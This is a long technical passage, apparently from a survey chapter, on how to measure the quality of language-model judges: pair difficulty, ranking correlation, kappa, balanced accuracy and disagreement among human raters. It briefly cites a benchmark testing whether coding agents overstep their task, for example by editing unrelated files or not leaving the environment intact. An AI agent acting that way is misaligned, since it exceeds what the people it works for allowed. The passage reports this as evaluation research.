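$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. The stronger output wins 52.5% of the time when the two strengths differ by 0.1, and 95.3% of the time when they differ by 3.

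Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, use this model to argue that common tests of judges count the wrong pairs. If the true difference is $\Delta$, the two possible verdicts have probabilities $\sigma(\Delta)$ and $\sigma(-\Delta)$, and

$$\ln \sigma(\Delta) - \ln \sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta$$

Reversing a verdict therefore changes the log-probability of the data by the size of the difference. A reversal on a close pair is ordinary noise, since under the model nearly half of such verdicts should go the other way, but a reversal on a distant pair is strong evidence that the judge made a mistake. Percent agreement weights both reversals equally.

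The formula shows that errors on distant pairs are more surprising, but not that they do more damage to the ranking. If every output meets every other equally often, the fitted ranking follows the number of wins, and any reversed verdict moves exactly one win. The damage comes from the direction in which errors accumulate. Take six texts, with text 1 the best, and compare each pair once:

| | Wins of texts 1 to 6 | Verdicts right | Spearman with true order |
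|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 15 of 15 | 1.00 |
| All five neighboring pairs reversed | 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 10 of 15 | 0.97 |
| Pairs 1–4, 1–5, 1–6, 2–6 and 3–6 reversed | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 10 of 15 | −0.29 |

When the judge reverses neighboring pairs, text 3 wrongly loses to text 4 but wrongly beats text 2, so its total stays the same. Errors on distant pairs don't cancel, because they always move wins from the best texts to the worst. With only a few errors, though, distant errors can lower the correlation no more than neighboring ones do. Reversing pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 gives a correlation of 0.83, while reversing 1–5, 1–6 and 2–6 gives 0.88.

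Brocai and Becker tested the argument with a simulation. They generated human verdicts from the Bradley–Terry model and built judges that each agreed with exactly 60% of them. The judges differed only in where their errors fell, ranging from evenly across all pairs to mostly on distant pairs. The more a judge's errors fell on distant pairs, the less its ranking matched the true one.

The effect was smaller for judges that guessed on close pairs than for judges that actively disagreed with people on them. It also shrank as agreement rose above 60%, because all the judges then produced nearly correct rankings. The simulation therefore gives more reason to worry about weak judges than about good ones.

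### Tests on school texts

Brocai and Becker then tested six small and mid-sized judges on two sets of 200 texts. The set from the CLEAR corpus contains reading passages that teachers had compared for difficulty, and the set from ASAP 2.0 contains student essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. Each judge compared every pair twice, with the texts in opposite orders. Consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge chose the same text both times.

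| CLEAR passages | Consistency, all pairs | Closest quarter | Most distant quarter | Spearman with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

Gemma-3-4B kept only 22% of its verdicts when the two texts swapped places, yet it ranked the passages about as well as GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%. Whenever its verdict changed, it had picked whichever text came first. These reversals count as ties, so they favor neither text, and the remaining verdicts, which came disproportionately from distant pairs, were enough for a rough ranking.

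Six judges on two corpora give 12 points for comparing consistency with ranking quality. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.897 for consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs, 0.559 for all pairs and 0.245 for the closest quarter. Only the correlation for the most distant quarter was statistically significant. But 12 points are too few to show that overall consistency is uninformative, and pooling the corpora hides a large difference between them. Using the published figures for each corpus separately, the correlation between overall consistency and ranking quality is about 0.37 on CLEAR and 0.83 on the essays. For distant pairs, it is about 0.81 and 0.99. Consistency on distant pairs is the better guide to ranking quality on both corpora, but overall consistency is also a fairly good guide on the essays.

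In practice, a researcher also needs human scores to know which pairs are distant, and anyone who has those scores can compare the judge's ranking with the human one directly. Brocai and Becker recommend this comparison where possible. Overall consistency remains attractive because it requires no human ratings.

### Five judges and nine systems

It is often said that judges can disagree with people on many single comparisons and still rank systems almost as people do. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a preregistered study, meaning that they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The responses came from nine systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Han and Kim predicted a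 median Cohen's kappa below 0.6 for single verdicts and a median $\tau$ above 0.8 for the system rankings.

| Judge | Kappa with human votes | $\tau$ with human ranking | System pairs in the wrong order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

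Agreement on single verdicts was low, as predicted, with a median kappa of 0.22. But the median $\tau$ was only 0.67, so the prediction about rankings failed. Two judges ranked the systems nearly as the voters did, and one judge's ranking was not much better than chance.

The results partly support Brocai and Becker. Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27, which would normally suggest a poor judge, but it put only two pairs of systems in the wrong order. Much of the disagreement may come from the voters, since each comparison had only one user's vote. However, kappa and $\tau$ never put two of these judges in opposite orders, and the judge with the highest agreement on single verdicts was also one of the two best at ranking systems.

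Five judges are a small sample. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. Han and Kim dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, though for logistical reasons. A ranking close to the voters' is not necessarily more correct, since voters may reward presentation over accuracy.

When human votes are unavailable, developers often repeat a comparison using a judge from another company. Voters had a statistically clear preference in 23 of the 33 pairs of systems that were compared directly in the sample. Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite each matched that preference on 22 pairs and made the same mistake on the other, so checking one against the other would not have exposed it. Requiring a second judge to agree removed most of Luna's errors, but only eight of the 23 pairs still had a conclusion.

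### When the leading models are close

Brocai and Becker concede that close pairs will matter more as judges improve, for example on leaderboards of similar top models. Their own tests used school texts of widely varying quality. A company deciding which of two leading models to release has only one pair to compare, probably a close one. A judge's good record on distant pairs is weak evidence that it will choose correctly there. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that automatic rankings of language models became much less reliable when the models performed similarly.

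A judge's consistent bias toward one system does the most harm on close pairs. In Han and Kim's data, Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's systems about 10 percentage points higher than the voters did. Suppose a judge has a bias of that size toward system Y:

| Share of voters who prefer X to Y | Share of judge's verdicts for X | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | X, correct |
| 55% | 45% | Y, wrong |

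More verdicts from this judge would only increase confidence in the wrong answer on the close pair. Han and Kim saw this pattern. On the pairs where voters leaned at least 10 points away from an even split, Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the human choice reliably on 22 of 23. Even with as many as 100 verdicts, Opus 5.5 failed on eight pairs and Luna on 16.

Measuring agreement on close pairs also requires many human votes. If 70% of people prefer one system, about 15 votes are enough to identify it with 95% reliability. If 55% prefer it, it takes about 270. Han and Kim had an average of 121 votes per pair, and the votes showed no clear preference for ten of their 33 pairs. An agreement statistic restricted to such pairs would largely measure how well the judge predicts noise. Soft pairwise accuracy limits this problem by comparing how certain the judge and the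 voters are, but it can't recover a preference when there are too few votes to show it.

Reporting agreement separately for several sizes of difference in human scores is therefore more useful than choosing one set of pairs for everyone. A developer screening dozens of weak and strong candidates can look at the distant pairs, and one comparing two finalists can look at the close ones. For close pairs, Deutsch, Dror and Roth recommend collecting direct human comparisons of the two systems instead of spreading the same number of ratings over systems of every quality.

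## Yes-or-no verdicts: percent agreement, kappa and balanced accuracy

In many safety tests, a judge decides only whether each output breaks a rule, and developers compare models by the share of outputs the judge flags. Violations are usually rare, so a judge can agree with people on nearly every output and still miss most violations.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, tested whether coding agents do things nobody asked for, such as editing unrelated files. Four of their checks needed a judge to read the agent's logs. To choose one, they had three annotators label 200 cases and measured how often each of three language models agreed with the majority:

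| | Read the right files | Followed instructions | Left the environment intact | Didn't waste resources | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 72.0% | 92.5% | 93.5% | 88.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 68.5% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0% | 70.5% | 74.0% | 48.0% | 69.4% |

Do and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Flash as the judge based on its average percent agreement, where it led Sonnet by 10 of 800 verdicts. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, but didn't use it to choose the judge. Percent agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how common the violations were. If agents wasted resources in only 4 of the 200 cases, a judge that never reported waste would also score 98%.

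### Several statistics from four counts

For yes-or-no verdicts, every agreement statistic comes from the same four counts:

| | Judge: violation | Judge: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: violation | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a miss |
| Humans: no violation | False positive (FP), a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

The usual statistics combine them as follows, taking the human label as the truth (a simplification, since people often disagree):

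| Statistic | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement, or accuracy | $(TP+TN)/n$ | Share of all verdicts that match |
| Precision | $TP/(TP+FP)$ | Of the outputs the judge flags, the share that are violations |
| Recall | $TP/(TP+FN)$ | Of the violations, the share the judge flags |
| Specificity | $TN/(TN+FP)$ | Of the harmless outputs, the share the judge passes |
| $F_1$ | $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$ | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
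| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity)/2 | Average accuracy on the two classes |
| Youden's $J$ | recall + specificity − 1 | Recall minus the false-alarm rate |
| Cohen's $\kappa$ | $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$ | Agreement beyond what chance would produce |

In the last formula, $p_o$ is the percent agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Youden's $J$, which comes from medical testing, equals $2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1$, so the two always rank judges in the same order.

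Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that developers should choose judges by balanced accuracy. Their main example has two judges and 1,000 outputs, 83 of them violations. The last column adds a useless judge that never flags anything.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP / FN | 63 / 20 | 47 / 36 | 0 / 83 |
| FP / TN | 133 / 784 | 69 / 848 | 0 / 917 |
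| Percent agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1 |
| $F_1$ | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Cohen's $\kappa$ | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Youden's $J$ | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 |

B scores higher than A on percent agreement, $F_1$ and kappa, but lower on balanced accuracy. The useless judge has the highest percent agreement.

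A finds 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms. Percent agreement counts all mistakes equally, so B leads by 48 verdicts. Balanced accuracy divides the number of each kind of mistake by the size of its class. The 16 extra violations are 19% of all violations, while the 64 extra false alarms are 7% of the harmless outputs, so A scores higher.

The winner also depends on how common violations are in the test set. Suppose each judge keeps the same recall and specificity while the share of violations changes. Each cell gives A's score, then B's:

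| Share of violations | Percent agreement | $F_1$ | $\kappa$ | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% / 92% | 0.09 / 0.13 | 0.08 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.75 |
| 8.3% | 85% / 90% | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.81 / 0.75 |
| 50% | 81% / 75% | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.81 / 0.75 |

If the test set has equally many violations and harmless outputs, A scores highest on all four statistics. Percent agreement then equals balanced accuracy, and kappa equals $J$. Collot and colleagues criticize the statistics other than balanced accuracy and $J$ for depending on the mix of outputs in the test set, since adding harmless outputs doesn't make a judge better or worse. They also object that $F_1$ depends on which class the researcher calls positive. If harmless outputs were the positive class, A's $F_1$ would be 0.91 instead of 0.45.

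When yes and no verdicts are almost evenly split, the statistics seldom disagree by much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had models check students' chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria. The answers met 59.5% of the criteria. In one setup, Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers, had higher accuracy than Gemini 3.8 Flash (76.6% to 76.1%, a gap of four verdicts out of 819) but lower kappa (0.49 to 0.52). The two models differed more in the kind of mistake they made. The Decider more often marked unmet criteria as met (45.5% of them, against 21.1% for Gemini), while Gemini more often marked met criteria as unmet (25.9%, against 8.4% for the Decider).

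### Kappa and its paradox

If humans label a share $x$ of the outputs as violations and the judge flags a share $y$, two raters who handed out those labels at random would agree on a share

$$p_e = xy + (1-x)(1-y)$$

For judge A, $x$ is 0.083 and $y$ is 0.196, so $p_e$ is 0.754 and $\kappa = (0.847-0.754)/(1-0.754) = 0.38$. A judge that never flags has a $\kappa$ of exactly 0, because its 91.7% agreement equals the agreement expected by chance. This is kappa's main advantage when violations are rare.

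But kappa can also be low, or even negative, for two raters who agree most of the time. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used a language model to summarize the legal issues in Italian tax-court decisions. Two tax-law experts then rated the form of 28 summaries from 1 to 5. They gave the same rating to 22 of the 28, or 78.6%, and never differed by more than a point, yet $\kappa$ was −0.11. (Both raters were people, but the arithmetic is the same for a judge and a person.) The published averages imply that the experts used only two ratings, in this pattern:

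| | Expert 2 gives 5 | Expert 2 gives 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 gives 5 | 22 | 2 |
| Expert 1 gives 4 | 4 | 0 |

The experts gave 5s so often that chance alone would produce 80.6% agreement:

$$p_e = \frac{24}{28}\cdot\frac{26}{28} + \frac{4}{28}\cdot\frac{2}{28} = 0.806, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.786-0.806}{1-0.806} = -0.11$$

Researchers call this the kappa paradox. The negative value is weak evidence of real disagreement, because it depends on six ratings of 4. If the experts' 4s had coincided on one summary, $\kappa$ would have been 0.26. There are too few weak summaries to tell whether the experts would recognize the same ones.

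Statisticians have proposed replacements that change the estimate of chance agreement. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets it to one half for two categories, which gives $2p_o - 1$. Gwet's AC1, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses

$$p_e = 2m(1-m), \qquad m = \frac{x+y}{2}$$

so chance agreement is low when nearly all ratings fall into one category. Treating 4 and 5 as the only categories, the experts' ratings have a PABAK of 0.57 and an AC1 of 0.74. Piccioli and colleagues reported 0.98, using a variant called AC2 that also gives partial credit for near misses on the five-point scale. The same 28 pairs of ratings therefore yield coefficients from −0.11 to 0.98.

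These replacements are reasonable for reporting that two experts rarely differed. For choosing a judge of rare violations, they bring back the problem that kappa solved:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's $\kappa$ | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The useless judge ranks first on both PABAK and AC1. PABAK only rescales percent agreement, so the two always rank judges in the same order.

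Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that high agreement can occur with a coefficient near zero for more than one reason. They had six judges answer yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's responses, such as whether it had refused a request. They had no human labels, so they measured only consistency. For this they used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and works for any number of raters.

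In one test, each judge saw the same responses in six languages. The responses were to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, and almost none were refusals. When asked whether a response was a refusal, Command A gave matching verdicts across languages 99.89% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 99.88%, but alpha was 0.00 for Command A and 0.86 for Gemini. With so few refusals, alpha depends almost entirely on whether a judge repeats its rare "yes" verdicts across languages.

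The six judges agreed 73.8% of the time on whether the English responses were safe, but alpha was −0.04. This time the judges really did disagree, because Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the responses unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice, and the other judges mostly did not. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement. The four counts, or the equivalent table for more raters, would show more directly whether the judges disagreed.

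### Raw agreement and kappa across 21 judges

The largest comparison of raw agreement with kappa is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, who collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. The judges chose the better of two responses on three benchmarks: MT-Bench, with expert preferences; JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct; and RewardBench, which pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. These verdicts aren't about rare violations, but the same two statistics apply. Each cell gives the percent agreement, then $\kappa$:

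| | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% / 0.51 | 96.4% / 0.84 | 95.6% / 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% / 0.49 | 95.6% / 0.88 | 94.3% / 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% / 0.48 | 92.0% / 0.78 | 94.2% / 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% / 0.44 | 81.7% / 0.63 | 94.4% / 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% / 0.47 | 66.4% / 0.28 | 89.2% / 0.77 |
| Average drop for all 21 judges | 39 points | 24 points | 10 points |

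The top judge changes with the statistic on two of the three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, Sonnet 4.6 ranks first by agreement and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first by kappa, while Sonnet 4 falls from sixth by agreement to 13th by kappa. These reversals involve small differences, though. The seven judges with the highest agreement on MT-Bench are within one percentage point of each other.

Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate, and that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a $\kappa$ of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance can't explain a drop that large. They put chance agreement at about one third, since there are three possible answers, and 85% agreement would then give a $\kappa$ of 0.77. Much of the drop probably comes from pairs that the humans rated as ties, which apparently count toward their kappa but not their percent agreement.

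RewardBench has no human ties, and the researchers placed the preferred response first or second with equal probability. Chance agreement is therefore one half and $\kappa$ is roughly $2p_o - 1$, so kappa is mostly percent agreement rescaled to lower values. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this formula gives 0.91, close to the reported 0.90.

The standard RewardBench loader puts every preferred response in position A. The human label is then always "A", so observed and chance agreement both equal the share of pairs for which the judge answers "A". Kappa is therefore 0 for every judge that makes any mistake, however accurate it is. Randomizing the positions removed this extreme form of the paradox, and kappa then ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

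High agreement between repeated runs can also hide position bias. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts, with a reliability of 0.992. But when they showed it each pair in both orders, it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time, where an unbiased judge would be near 50%. A judge that always picked the same position would be perfectly consistent, but its verdicts would not depend on the quality of the responses. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend swapping the positions and testing on at least two benchmarks, in addition to reporting kappa.

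### How a judge shrinks the difference between two models

Collot and colleagues base their case for balanced accuracy on how developers use the verdicts. Suppose a model's true violation rate is $x$. The judge flags violations at a rate equal to its recall, $R$, and harmless outputs at its false-alarm rate, $F$, which is 1 minus specificity. The share of outputs it flags is therefore

$$y = Rx + F(1-x) = F + (R-F)\,x$$

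For two models with violation rates $x_1$ and $x_2$, the false alarms in the term $F$ cancel:

$$y_2 - y_1 = (R-F)(x_2-x_1) = J\,(x_2-x_1)$$

So $J$ is the factor by which a judge shrinks a true difference in violation rates. For the lenient trivia judge described earlier, $J$ was 0.55. Here is the effect for judges A and B on two models with violation rates of 8% and 12%:

| | Flagged for model 1 | Flagged for model 2 | Difference |
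|---|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 8.0% | 12.0% | 4.0 points |
| Judge A | 19.4% | 21.9% | 2.5 points |
| Judge B | 11.5% | 13.4% | 2.0 points |

Both judges flag too much, and A exaggerates the violation rates more than B does. But A preserves more of the difference between the two models' rates, which is what a developer comparing them wants to see.

Collot and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation of 100,000 runs. Each run had five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three judges with random recall and false-alarm rates between 0 and 1. The judges ranked the models from 200 outputs each, and the agreement statistics were calculated from a separate set of 800 labeled outputs. (The paper's appendix gives 2,000 for both numbers.) The researchers measured how often the judge with the best score on each statistic also ranked the models best.

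| Statistic used to choose the judge | Best judge chosen | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-$F_1$ ($F_1$ averaged over both classes) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| $F_1$ | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy was also the least affected when the labeled set contained few violations. When violations fell from half of the labels to under 5%, the loss from choosing an evaluator by accuracy more than doubled, while the loss from choosing by balanced accuracy rose only slightly.

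These judges are less realistic than the models. Because both rates are drawn at random, half of the judges flag harmless outputs more often than violations, and no team would consider using them. The simulation therefore partly measures how well each statistic screens out such judges. Choosing between two decent judges, such as A and B, is a harder test.

### Shrinkage and sampling noise

Shrinkage does little harm by itself, since a developer who knows a judge's error rates can reverse it. Rearranging the formula gives $x = (y-F)/J$, which converts the 19.6% that judge A flagged on the original test set back to the true 8.3%. But the correction can't remove sampling noise, because dividing by $J$ enlarges the noise along with the difference.

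A judge that raises many false alarms also produces more noise. With $n$ outputs per model, the flagged share varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{y(1-y)/n}$. The judge that separates two similar models better is therefore the one with the higher ratio

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{y(1-y)}}$$

| True violation rate | Judge A | Judge B | Who needs more outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.71 | 1.81 | A needs 11% more |
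| 7% | 1.57 | 1.57 | Equal |
| 8.3% | 1.55 | 1.53 | B needs 2% more |
| 20% | 1.39 | 1.30 | B needs 14% more |

A's $J$ is 25% higher than B's, but at the example's 8.3% violation rate this gives A almost no advantage for comparing models. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 8% and 12%, a developer would need roughly 4,300 outputs per model with A, 4,400 with B and 900 with a perfect judge. When violations are rarer than about 7%, B is the better judge for comparing models, although its balanced accuracy is lower.

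The second example from Collot and colleagues contradicts them more clearly. Of 1,000 outputs, 200 are violations. The first judge finds 50 of them and raises 20 false alarms, and the second finds 40 and raises none. Collot and colleagues call the first judge better because its balanced accuracy is 0.61, against 0.60 for the second. But the ratio is 0.88 for the first judge and 1.02 for the second, so the first would need 34% more outputs to separate the same two models. It would remain worse at any violation rate up to 50%, the whole range in the simulation.

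Multiplying this ratio by $\sqrt{x(1-x)}$, which is the same for all judges on a given test set, gives the Pearson correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, coded as 0 and 1. Correlation is a better guide than balanced accuracy for comparing models with similar violation rates from a limited number of outputs, as long as the labeled set has about the same share of violations as the models' outputs. If the shares differ, a developer can calculate the ratio from the judge's recall, its false-alarm rate and the expected violation rate. Collot and colleagues dismissed correlation as measuring the wrong thing and left it out of their simulation.

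Recall is hard to estimate when violations are rare. Judge A's recall of 0.76 is based on 83 violations, so its 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With only ten violations, the margin would be about 27 points. Balanced accuracy doesn't change systematically with the share of violations, but it becomes very noisy when there are few, because recall on violations makes up half of the average.

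These calculations all assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every model. If judge A's false-alarm rate were 14.5% for one model and 17.5% for another, the flagged shares would differ by 2.8 points even if both models had a violation rate of 8.3%. That is more than the 2.5-point gap produced by a true four-point difference in violation rates. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of agreement statistic fixes this problem. A developer can check for it by measuring the judge's recall and specificity separately for each model.

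### Screening single outputs

People may also use a judge to decide what happens to each output, for example by sending the flagged ones to a human reviewer. The consequences of each miss and each false alarm then matter, rather than differences between models.

On the original counts, A has 16 fewer misses than B and 64 more false alarms, so A is cheaper only if a miss costs more than $64/16 = 4$ false alarms. For any violation rate $x$, the break-even point is

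$$\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} = \frac{1-x}{x}\cdot\frac{F_A-F_B}{R_A-R_B} = 0.362\cdot\frac{1-x}{x}$$

At a violation rate of 1%, A is the better choice only if a miss is worse than about 36 false alarms. In a service that screens 100,000 outputs a day, of which 1,000 are violations, A would flag about 15,100 outputs and catch 759 violations, while B would flag about 8,000 and catch 566. A would therefore catch 193 more violations, but reviewers would have to check about 6,900 more harmless outputs. If each review takes five minutes, A is better only if catching one more violation justifies about three hours of a reviewer's time.

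Neither judge is worth using if misses are cheap enough, and flagging everything is best if they are expensive enough. The table shows which option costs least for each price of a miss, measured in false alarms:

| Cheapest option | 8.3% violations | 1% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | below 1.5 | below 13 |
| Judge B | 1.5 to 4 | 13 to 36 |
| Judge A | 4 to 39 | 36 to 351 |
| Flag everything | above 39 | above 351 |

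Percent agreement counts a missed violation the same as one false alarm, which is why the judge that never flags came out on top. Balanced accuracy counts a missed violation as much as several false alarms, with the number equal to the harmless outputs per violation, about 11 in the original example and 99 at a violation rate of 1%. Such weights may be right for leaked passwords or instructions for making weapons. They are probably too high for mildly rude replies, especially if the service blocks flagged outputs and each false alarm deprives a user of a useful answer. Collot and colleagues concede that some applications need a different balance of errors, and give the example of safety teams that want very high recall.

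If a judge gives scores, the developer also has to choose the threshold above which an output counts as a violation. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the number of false alarms, so A and B could be the same model at two thresholds. Collot and colleagues recommend using separate labeled data to choose the threshold with the highest $J$. For screening, the developer should instead choose the threshold that minimizes the expected harm from missed violations and false alarms, calculated with the violation rate in real traffic, which may be far lower than in the labeled set.

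## When human raters disagree with each other

The statistics for yes-or-no verdicts require one correct label per output, but carefully built datasets include labels from several people, who often disagree. Researchers must combine those labels into a single reference label to compute agreement, and the method they choose can change which judge ranks first.

### Majority vote, average or full distribution

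There are three common methods. Majority vote keeps the most frequent label, averaging keeps the mean, and the distribution keeps the share of raters who chose each label. Here is what the first two do to five people's ratings of three replies on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Ratings | Majority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Reply B | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | tie between 1 and 5 | 3.0 |
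| Reply C | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | 1 | 2.6 |

Averaging makes A and B look the same, although the raters all found A mediocre but disagreed about B. Majority vote gives C the lowest rating, although two of the five raters gave it the highest.

For yes-or-no labels, the average is simply the share of raters who said yes, so it contains the full distribution. The choice is then between that share and the majority. Suppose ten people say whether each of four replies is rude, and two judges estimate the probability of "rude":

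| | People who say "rude" | Majority | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 100% | rude | 100% | 90% |
| Reply 2 | 40% | not rude | 0% | 55% |
| Reply 3 | 40% | not rude | 0% | 40% |
| Reply 4 | 20% | not rude | 0% | 15% |
| Average | 50% | | 25% | 50% |

P matches the majority on all four replies and Q on only three, but Q is much closer to the human shares, with a mean squared error of 0.009 against 0.09 for P. Q also correctly estimates that half of all human verdicts were "rude", while P estimates a quarter.

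Which judge is better depends on why the raters disagreed. If the question has one right answer and some raters made mistakes, the majority vote removes those mistakes and P is the better judge. If people really differ about what is rude, Q is the better guide to how many users a reply will offend.

A statistic for comparing distributions can also involve a hidden choice. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where lower is better, compares the human shares $h_k$ with the judge's probabilities $j_k$ over the possible answers $k$:

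$$\text{KL}(h\,\|\,j) = \sum_k h_k \ln\frac{h_k}{j_k}$$

The order changes which judge scores better. With the human shares first, Q averages 0.04 and P is infinitely bad, because P gave zero probability to an answer that some people chose. With the judge first, P averages 0.31 and Q is infinitely bad, because Q gave a 10% chance of "not rude" to a reply that everyone called rude. If the zeros are replaced with a small number such as 0.01, Q scores better in both orders, but on real data the two orders can still rank the judges differently.

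### Letting raters mark every acceptable answer

Even the full distribution can mislead if a single rater finds more than one answer acceptable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. For example, a comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. Most rating tasks use forced choice, where the rater must pick one answer. A response set instead lets the rater mark every answer that could reasonably apply.

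Suppose two groups of ten people rate the same comment:

| | Only "toxic" is acceptable | Both are acceptable | Only "not toxic" is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

If the four undecided people in group 2 pick "not toxic" when forced to choose, both groups produce three votes for "toxic" and seven against. But seven people in group 2 would accept the label "toxic". If a service removes any comment that at least half of its raters could call toxic, it should keep the comment based on group 1's views and remove it based on group 2's. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal the response sets unless the options cover every combination of answers, for example by including a "maybe" option reserved for raters who find both answers reasonable.

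A judge can therefore score lower on agreement just because it settles doubtful cases differently from people. In group 2, a judge that says "toxic" when forced to choose one answer, but marks both when allowed to, disagrees with the human majority. It would still lead the service to the right decision.

Guerdan and colleagues measured the harm on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They had each judge rate every item ten times in each format. They then picked the judge that scored best on each agreement statistic and checked how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property is.

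Statistics that compare single labels, such as percent agreement and Cohen's kappa, often led to the choice of a poor judge. Among the forced-choice statistics, KL divergence, computed against the share of people who chose each label, did best. The mean squared error between response sets was the most reliable overall. It compares the share of people who accept each answer with the share of repeated ratings in which the judge accepts it. It worked almost as well when the researchers had both forced-choice and response-set ratings for only 100 items and estimated the rest.

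Mistral Small ranked first of eight judges on toxicity when measured by response sets, but seventh when measured by forced choice. The forced-choice winner, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was 30% worse at matching human decisions about what to block. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on summary fluency when measured by KL divergence in the less reliable direction. Choosing it over the best judge would have added 28 percentage points of error to the estimated share of fluent summaries. In the final version of the study, which had nine judges, Guerdan and colleagues reported that the largest loss from relying on forced choice was 31%.

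These losses depend on an assumption about the human raters. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to construct the human response sets. They assumed that a rater who chose the negative answer, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one with some probability $\beta$, the same for every item in a task. They varied $\beta$ over the range they had measured in the judges, which ran from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. Nobody knows whether people fall in that range. KL divergence did nearly as well as response sets until $\beta$ reached about 0.2 to 0.3, so a team whose raters seldom find both answers acceptable would gain little from collecting response sets. The comparison also favors response sets because both uses were scored against them.

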